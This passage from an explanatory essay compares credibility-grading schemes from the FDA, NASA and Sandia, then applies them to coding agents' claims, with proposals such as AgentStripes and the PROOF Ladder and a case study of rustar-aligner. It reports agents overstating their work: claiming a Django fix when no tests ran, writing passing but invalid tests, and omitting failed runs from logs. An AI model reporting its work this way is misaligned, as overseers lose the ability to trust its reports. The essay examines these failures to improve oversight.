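The draft works through the first three steps for two invented cases. In one, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and all participants in earlier trials spent 24 hours under observation in a clinic. The company now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants, who would go home after their dose. The model alone would determine who goes home, so its influence is high. A participant wrongly sent home might not get treatment in time, so the consequence is also high, and the FDA rates the model's risk as high.

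In the other case, an AI system inspects images of vials to check that each contains the right volume of an injectable drug. The consequence of an error is again high, but the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from every batch. This lowers the system's influence, and the FDA rates its risk as medium.

How far the extra check should lower the rating depends on what it can detect. If the manufacturer measured 30 randomly chosen vials and found all of them correct, it could be 95% confident only that no more than about 10% of the batch was wrong. The sample would probably reveal a system that had failed badly, but not one that occasionally missed an underfilled vial.

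The FDA proposes stricter acceptance criteria and more detailed documentation for high-risk models. It also uses the term "tuning data" for what machine-learning researchers often call a validation set, which avoids a common confusion.

The document is still a draft, and FDA's page labels it "Not for implementation". Its recommendations would not be binding even in a final version.

| Scheme | Written for | Form of the grades | How risk enters |
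|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's standard | Any simulation that NASA uses | Eleven factors, levels 0 to 4 | Decides how much of the standard applies |
| Sandia's maturity model | Engineering simulations | Six elements, levels 0 to 3 | Higher levels suit decisions with higher consequences |
| ASME V&V 40 | Physics-based models of medical devices | Options that the team defines for each factor | Guides the choice of option |
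| FDA's draft | AI models that supply evidence about drugs | No levels; a decision on adequacy | Sets how strict the plan and criteria should be |

### NASA's advice on AI models

In February 2026, NASA approved a new edition of the handbook that accompanies its standard. The handbook includes a section on AI and distinguishes several roles for an AI model, which can be the simulation, supply inputs to one, or automate part of the work. If the model predicts how a real system will respond, NASA expects the team to apply the standard much as it would to other statistical models. The standard fits chatbots and AI meeting note-takers less well, and NASA recommends other criteria for these tools.

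To show that an AI model is credible, a team should explain where the training data came from and how it designed and trained the model, and should test the model on data that played no part in training. NASA regards the choice and preparation of the data as perhaps the most important part of the evidence. It suggests checking four things:

- whether there is enough data to fit every parameter of the model with the confidence that the application needs
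- whether the data includes abnormal conditions as well as normal ones
- whether the data contains coincidental patterns
- whether the data is so clean that the model will fail on noisy real inputs

The falling-ball tests could easily contain a coincidental pattern. If the crew happened to drop orange balls on windy days and white ones on calm days, a model trained on the results might learn that orange balls fall differently. It would then do well on further tests from the same days but badly on an orange ball in still air.

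A neural network that is too simple cannot reproduce the real system's range of responses, but one that is too complex may learn coincidences in its training data.

Many teams cannot do all of these checks because they cannot inspect a commercial model's internals or its training data. Even developers of "open" models often release the parameters but not the training data. Under the 2024 standard, a team needs to know the sources of all significant data to reach level 1 for data pedigree. A team that uses a closed model as its simulation may therefore have to report level 0 for that factor, even if the model agrees well with measurements. NASA does not average the factors, so the good validation result would still be visible alongside the low level for data pedigree.

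Engineers train AI models called surrogates on the inputs and outputs of slower simulations to get approximate answers quickly. Surrogates need particular care because they have all the assumptions and limits of the original simulation as well as their own. If the original leaves out air resistance, a surrogate that copies it perfectly will be just as wrong about how a table-tennis ball flies.

A coding agent that writes a simulation seems to count as AI that automates part of the work, and NASA asks teams to consider how such help affects credibility. The finished program is in one respect easier to assess than a neural network that makes the predictions itself, because the program's equations and constants are in the code. A reviewer can trace the ball's terminal speed to a measurement, or discover that the agent made it up.

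### Diligence and accuracy

A level describes the evidence for a prediction, but readers can mistake it for a measure of the prediction's accuracy. Critics inside NASA disliked this kind of summary from the start. According to Zang and colleagues, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs many of NASA's robotic missions, supported the 2008 standard's requirements but objected to its scale. Its project managers wanted to see the raw data, and the laboratory preferred an optional checklist. Some engineers also felt that the scale cast doubt on their technical credibility. The strongest resistance was to a factor for people's qualifications, which strongly influenced decision-makers. The 2024 edition has eleven factors, and this is not one of them.

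The more fundamental objection is that the levels rate how a team did its work, and a careful team can still be wrong. Blattnig and colleagues concede this, and they expect some results with low ratings to prove closer to later measurements than results with high ones. They maintain that such cases will be exceptions on a well-chosen scale.

They also point out that accuracy cannot be graded when it matters most, because nobody has measurements of the real system in its real environment. If those measurements existed, the decision-makers would not need the simulation. The levels are therefore meant to accompany a best estimate and its stated uncertainty. Suppose two teams both predict that a ball will fall for 11.7 s, give or take 0.3 s, but one measured the terminal speed of 20 balls and the other guessed it. The teams' levels for input pedigree and uncertainty would differ, and a sensible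 film crew would trust the first team's margin more.

Sandia's model similarly does not assess whether a prediction is accurate enough to meet an application's requirements, so engineers have to judge that separately.

The objection applies less to NASA's current validation levels than to the 2008 forerunner. On the forerunner's scale, level 4 depends on how thoroughly a team has compared the simulation with experiments and estimated the errors. NASA's current levels 2 to 4 also require the results to agree with the measurements, so a model that fails a thorough test cannot reach them. But each project chooses its own tolerance, so readers can't compare the accuracy of two models from their levels alone. A level 4 model that has to be right within 2 s may be less accurate than a level 3 model that has to be right within 0.1 s.

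Blattnig and colleagues assume that rigour and credibility are linked, which is plausible but could be tested. Researchers could collect predictions that teams graded before anyone made the relevant measurements, and count how often the true values fell within the stated ranges. If the levels are informative, teams' 95% intervals should contain the true value about 95% of the time for predictions graded at high levels, and noticeably less often for those graded at low levels.

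## Grading the evidence behind an agent's claims

A coding agent usually ends a task with a short report, for example that it fixed the bug and the tests pass. Someone who accepts the work without inspecting it relies on that report, much as NASA's managers rely on a summary of a simulation. The managers can use NASA's levels to see how strong the evidence is, but agents rarely report how strong their evidence is, and they often claim more than it shows.

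### Correct verdicts in overstated reports

*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) separates three things that a report on a software check can get right or wrong: what happened when the check ran, whether it passed, and how much the result establishes. Two language models wrote 128 reports in total, each covering four versions of 16 checks. The versions differed in whether the record of the run was complete or missing and whether the description of the bug was present or withheld.

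All 122 of the models' verdicts were correct, but only 95 of the reports also gave the right facts and claimed no more than the evidence allowed. Of the other 27 (22%), 16 misreported the facts and 11 had the facts right but claimed too much. A reader who looked only at the verdicts would have missed these errors.

Models can also claim too little. In a separate experiment, one model under one set of instructions got the facts right in 40 of 50 responses. It gave the right verdict in 32 of those but withheld judgment in the other eight. Simply training agents to be more cautious could therefore make this problem worse.

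Gao also studied 118 attempts by two small open models at 31 software repair tasks. In one attempt, the agent claimed to have fixed a bug in the web framework Django, although neither requested test suite had run. Its edit had broken a function that the test runner needs to start.

A passing test supported another false claim. Programs often hold output in memory briefly, and "flushing" sends it on immediately. One of Django's output objects had a bug that made it ignore requests to flush. One model's repair flushed after every write but still ignored the explicit request. The project's own test wrote some text, requested a flush, wrote more text, and then checked only whether any flush had happened. The writes had caused one, so the test passed. When Gao cleared the record of flushes just before the explicit request, the repair failed. It also introduced a new bug by crashing on output objects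 that can write but cannot flush.

A repair can work even if the agent's explanation of the bug is false. For one bug in a JSON library, an agent blamed the wrong part of the code in its notes, yet the repairs that models made with those notes passed all 32 checks. Those results support the claim that the bug was fixed, but not the agent's explanation of its cause.

Gao chose tasks likely to show such problems and used small models, so the study does not show how often stronger agents overstate their work. Li and colleagues describe two more cases in their field report on scientific software, both from a data-compression library. In the first, the agent wrote plausible tests that passed but were not valid, and the developer caught its wrong methods only by reading the code. In the second, the agent stated with certainty that the library had reached its maximum speed, until the developer found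 a way to make it faster.

### What developers let others check

Overstated claims do less harm when readers can check them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed what the developers of research agents make public. Of 24 runnable systems, 83% came with their code, but only 38% came with random seeds (the starting numbers for a program's random choices) or execution traces (records of what the system did). The 38% includes systems that released either one, so the share that released both may be lower.

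A reader who has only the code can run the system again, but agents make different choices on different runs. If the new result is worse, the reader can't tell whether the published result was typical or the best of many attempts.

Nine of the systems ran a closed loop, in which the results of one experiment feed into the next without a person stepping in. Only one of the nine had outside validation within the loop, and that system predates agents based on language models. The survey is small and mostly covers AI research. Its two raters agreed less often on autonomy than on released files, so its figures for autonomy are less reliable.

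### Grading an agent, a project or a single claim

Three proposals from late 2026 try to make such evidence easier to judge. They grade different things.

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) grades one released version of an agent from 0 to 7 stripes. It assesses which of 40 capabilities the developers built in, such as a limit on how long the agent can run or a requirement that a person approve consequential actions. Each capability gets a rating from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong), and the evidence for that rating gets its own level, with a corresponding credit.

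| Evidence for a capability | Credit |
|---|---|
| None that anyone could assess | 0 |
| Documentation | 0.50 |
| Code or configuration | 0.70 |
| The developer's own runs, with integrity checks | 0.85 |
| A published test suite that anyone can rerun | 0.95 |
| The assessor's own tests | 1.00 |
| Tests by someone independent of developer and assessor | 1.00 |

The score multiplies each rating, as a fraction of 3, by the credit, and gives more weight to capabilities whose absence could do more harm. An agent earns a stripe for every 12.5 points out of 100, but it also has to meet minimum requirements. For more than two stripes, someone must have demonstrated the main safety behaviours in actual runs, and the seventh stripe requires independent tests.

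Multiplying a safeguard's rating by its evidence level partly undoes the benefit of separating them. A strong safeguard that appears only in the documentation scores 3/3 × 0.50 = 0.50, slightly more than an adequate one that an assessor found in the code, which scores 2/3 × 0.70 = 0.47. Naik and colleagues therefore also report the ratings and evidence levels separately.

They tried the method on 30 public agent projects, using language models as judges. The judges read code and documentation, but nobody ran the agents, so no project could earn more than two stripes. Seventeen projects earned one stripe, and one project earned two. The other 12 had no definite level because the judges had not seen files they needed. The team has not yet calibrated the credits or shown that agents with more stripes fail less often.

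Barnes (2026) uses a scale called the PROOF Ladder to grade a research project that involved coding agents in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*. PROOF stands for provenance, reproducibility, openness, oversight and falsifiability.

| Level | What the researchers have to do |
|---|---|
| 1. Self-consistent | Keep code and data under version control, with tests that cover nearly all the code |
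| 2. Published | Release the data and state how they used AI |
| 3. Reproducible | Publish instructions that recreate the results, ideally byte for byte, and confirm that they work |
| 4. Traceable | Publish the raw data, every change to the files and all conversations with the agents |
| 5. Regenerated | Build the analysis again with a different agent and get results within published tolerances |
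| 6. Attested | Have independent researchers regenerate the results and confirm this publicly |

The ladder guards against a common accident in which an agent changes the script for step 2 of an analysis without telling anyone, leaving a figure from step 8 out of date. Someone who tracks every change can notice this.

But the ball program that ignores air resistance could reach all six levels, because every team that started from the school equation would get the same wrong time for a table-tennis ball. Barnes states that even level 6 does not show that a result is true, since the observations may be faulty or several agents may introduce the same bug. Barnes also writes that it is an open question whether checking agents' work to this standard takes less effort than working without agents.

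Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, grades neither agents nor projects but sets out how to test one claim. Before anyone reaches a verdict, the parties agree on four things:

- the policy that the claim refers to, including its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, and who writes them
- the rule for reaching a verdict

The verdict is "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". An undecidable verdict has to name the missing record.

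An agent's log can't by itself establish that its program passed every test run, because the agent may have left out a failed run. Such a log may be identical to that of an agent that had no failed run, so anyone who reads only the log has to give both agents the same verdict and can never safely call the claim "supported". Zhao proves a general version of this argument and shows that digital signatures don't help, because they protect only the entries that exist. Zhao also cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and false entries. A tamper-evident log kept by the agent's own software revealed none of them, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28.

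A single reliable record of a failed run is enough to contradict an agent's claim that every test run passed. Supporting the claim requires evidence that no run is missing, such as the log of a test server that the agent cannot bypass.

Zhao lists the minimum evidence needed for six common types of claim. For one type, claims about evaluations, the developer has to name the version tested and compare the score with a trivial alternative. One tool for spotting agents with too many permissions scored 0.654 on a scale from 0 to 1, not much better than the 0.601 scored by flagging every agent. On two of the six data sources, the tool did slightly worse than flagging everything. Zhao has not tested the method as a whole, and the paper's main worked example uses invented records.

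### A scale with two ranks

None of these proposals separately grades whether code meets its specification and whether it serves its intended use. The scale below does, but it is the author's own untested illustration, adapted from NASA's levels for verification and validation.

| Rank | Verification: does the code meet its specification? | Validation: does the code serve its intended use? |
|---|---|---|
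| 0 | There is only the agent's word | Nobody has stated the use, or confirmed that the specification suits it |
| 1 | Recorded checks pass, but the agent supplied the expected results | Someone who knows the use has confirmed that the specification suits it |
| 2 | Results match expected results from another source, for at least some important requirements | The code meets a criterion fixed in advance, under representative conditions, for at least some important outputs |
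| 3 | The same, for all important requirements and much of the range of inputs | The same, under real operating conditions, for all important outputs and much of the range |
| 4 | The same, for every requirement and every input that the claim covers | The same, for every output that people rely on and the whole range |

As at NASA, a claim also has to meet the conditions of every lower rank, and nobody should average the two numbers. The ranks apply to a claim, so the claim has to specify the code version, the use, the range of inputs and the source of the expected results.

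Unlike NASA's, the verification ranks depend on who supplied the expected results, which an assessor can usually find out.

### "This program can replace STAR"

The rustar-aligner project, in which agents rewrote the RNA program STAR, is a good test of the scale. The contributors call the result a drop-in replacement that takes the same arguments and gives nearly identical output. The new program is meant to take STAR's place in existing analyses without changing their conclusions.

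The main evidence is the comparison with STAR (version 2.7.11b, with the same index and settings) on 10,000 yeast reads. The programs agreed on five properties for more than 99.8% of reads, leaving aside random choices between equally good positions. The expected results came from STAR, so the claim reaches verification rank 2.

It does not reach rank 3. The team's trials in an analysis pipeline exposed faults that the five properties did not cover, including wrong counts of unmapped reads. Yeast is also an easy case for one of STAR's main tasks, aligning reads whose parts match separate places in the genome. Such reads occur because cells cut stretches called introns out of many RNA molecules. Few yeast genes contain introns, but most human genes do.

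The project also has 396 passing tests. Li and colleagues don't say where the tests' expected results come from, so the number alone does not raise the rank.

For validation, the claim reaches rank 1. The contributors include people who maintain analysis pipelines that use STAR, and they decided that the new program should reproduce STAR's output as closely as possible. Their pipeline trials are the right kind of evidence for rank 2, but the published account describes the faults that the trials exposed without giving an acceptance criterion or a final comparison of the gene activity estimates that biologists would use.

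The evidence supports a narrower claim. The programs disagreed on 0.185% of single reads. If the tested reads are a random sample of those from the same source, the true rate is between about 0.11% and 0.29%, with 95% confidence. The team could therefore say that, for single reads from this yeast source and with these settings, the tested version agrees with STAR 2.7.11b on the five properties at least 99.7% of the time, apart from random choices.

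| Claim about rustar-aligner | Verification | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| It can replace STAR | 2 | 1 |
| It agrees with STAR on five properties for at least 99.7% of reads from this yeast source | 3 | 1 |
| It agreed with STAR at the published rates on the 10,000 tested reads | 4 | 1 |

The last row shows a weakness of the scale. Anyone can reach verification rank 4 by claiming nothing beyond the cases already tested, but such a claim is useless to a laboratory with other reads. Ranks are comparable only between claims of similar breadth, so readers need to look at the claim before its ranks.

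The middle row also assumes that the team kept the 10,000 reads out of development, which Li and colleagues do not say. If the agents corrected the program until it matched STAR on those reads, it would probably agree with STAR less often on new ones. Comparing the two on a fresh sample of yeast reads would settle this with little effort.

Even a high rate of agreement may not be enough for a user's purpose. One human dataset in the same field report has about 186 million reads. If the programs disagreed on 0.117% of them, as they did for paired yeast reads, they would disagree on about 218,000 reads. These differences would hardly matter if they were spread over thousands of genes, but if most of them came from a few genes, they could change the conclusions about those genes.

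To earn validation rank 2, the team could run the pipeline on human samples with each program and require the estimates of gene activity to agree within a margin fixed in advance. They would also need to repeat the comparison as their program changes. They have already replaced the part that builds the genome index since reaching near-agreement with STAR, although the new part produces identical indexes. Under Naik and colleagues' strict rule, a level applies only to the version assessed and lapses with the next release.

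### Who assigns the ranks

In the scientific software projects, people usually had to judge whether the agents had finished. Separate language models could do more of this judging, but the AgentStripes trial suggests that the ranks they assign depend heavily on which evidence they see.

Each judge in the trial read a selection of files, typically 11 from a project with more than 100. When a new panel of judges read the same selections, 27 of 30 projects kept their level. In another comparison, the panel changed and the selection usually did too, and 11 of 22 projects kept their level, which is no better than chance. The judges' quotations appeared in the files they cited 99% of the time, but nobody has yet measured whether those quotations supported the ratings.

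An assessor, human or not, should be able to ask for any file. The assessor should also report "I did not see the evidence" separately from "there is no evidence", because rank 0 is fair only in the second case.

An assessor can see the evidence and still misread it. Django's developers wrote the test that the faulty flush repair passed, so a hasty assessor would give that repair verification rank 2. Gao showed that the test hardly depended on the behaviour it was supposed to check. The test still passed without its explicit flush request, even on the official repair, apparently because Python flushes an output object when disposing of it.

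As a general safeguard, Barnes recommends deliberately breaking the code, for example by changing "<" to ">", and confirming that at least one test fails. This is called mutation testing. Some changes do not affect what a program does, so a test that still passes is not always flawed. Even so, an assessor could reasonably refuse to count a test as evidence if nobody has ever seen it fail.

### Ranks earned by paperwork

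Agents can easily write documentation, so a scale that rewards it is easy to exploit. Naik and colleagues admit that a developer can raise an agent's ratings by describing safeguards that do not exist. In their trial, 22 of the 30 projects met the basic requirements, but 20 of those 22 relied on documentation alone for at least one requirement. A stricter rule that accepts documentation only for the agent's stated purpose would have lowered the level of 12 projects.

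On the two-rank scale, documents alone cannot raise verification above rank 0, and tests that the agent wrote for itself cannot raise it above rank 1, even if there are hundreds of them. Validation rank 1 is easier to abuse because it requires only that a knowledgeable person confirm the specification. An agent can write a persuasive specification in seconds, and a busy manager may approve it without reading it.

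Zhao addresses a similar problem in approvals for an agent's actions. A click in the agent's own chat window is weak evidence of approval, because the agent's software records it and it may not cover the details of the action. A separate server should record the approval and those details. A team could likewise tie its approval to the exact text of a specification, so that any later change needs new approval. Zhao concedes that no such record can show what the approver understood.

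### How independent the evidence has to be

Naik and colleagues require a tester independent of both the developer and the assessor for their highest evidence level. If a language model answers during the test, it must come from a different provider than the agent's model. They present no evidence that changing providers helps, and it added nothing in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, the study of small functions described earlier.

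The source of the expected results seems more important. STAR existed before rustar-aligner, so the agents could not shape its output to suit their own code. However, the team let the agents edit a copy of STAR to add debugging messages, so a final comparison should use an unmodified copy to keep the expected results independent. Anyone can obtain the standard release named in the published comparison.

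The test cases should also be new to the agent's developers. To show that an agent resists malicious instructions hidden in its inputs, Naik and colleagues require it to be tested on at least 20 attacks that the developers have not seen and to resist all of them. By the calculation used earlier for invoices, an agent that resists all 20 could still fail against up to about 14% of similar attacks, so even an independent test can have too few cases.

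Fully independent checking takes a lot of work, but sampling can make it practical. When developers submit their own runs, the AgentStripes assessor repeats a random selection of them where possible. A team could likewise check a few of an agent's claims thoroughly each week, as long as the agent can't predict which ones.

### Changes that are cheap to undo

NASA asks for less rigour when a wrong decision would do little harm, and the same reasoning applies to an agent's small edits. Suppose one in 20 edits to an internal web page goes wrong, someone notices at once, and undoing the edit takes ten minutes. The average loss is half a minute per edit, so spending an hour ranking the evidence for each edit would take far more time than it could save.

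Now suppose that one in 20 changes to an analysis program introduces an error that nobody notices for months, and that repeating the affected work takes 100 hours. The average loss is five hours per change, so spending an hour assessing each change is worthwhile if it prevents more than a fifth of these errors. Restoring the old code may take a minute in both cases, but the error in the second case wastes more time because people use the results before anyone finds it.

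For a small change, the agent can state what it compared. In the HI.SIM project, it could say that the new version's output matched the old version's byte for byte on four test workloads. A reader would learn more from that sentence, along with the files needed to repeat the comparison, than from a pair of ranks.
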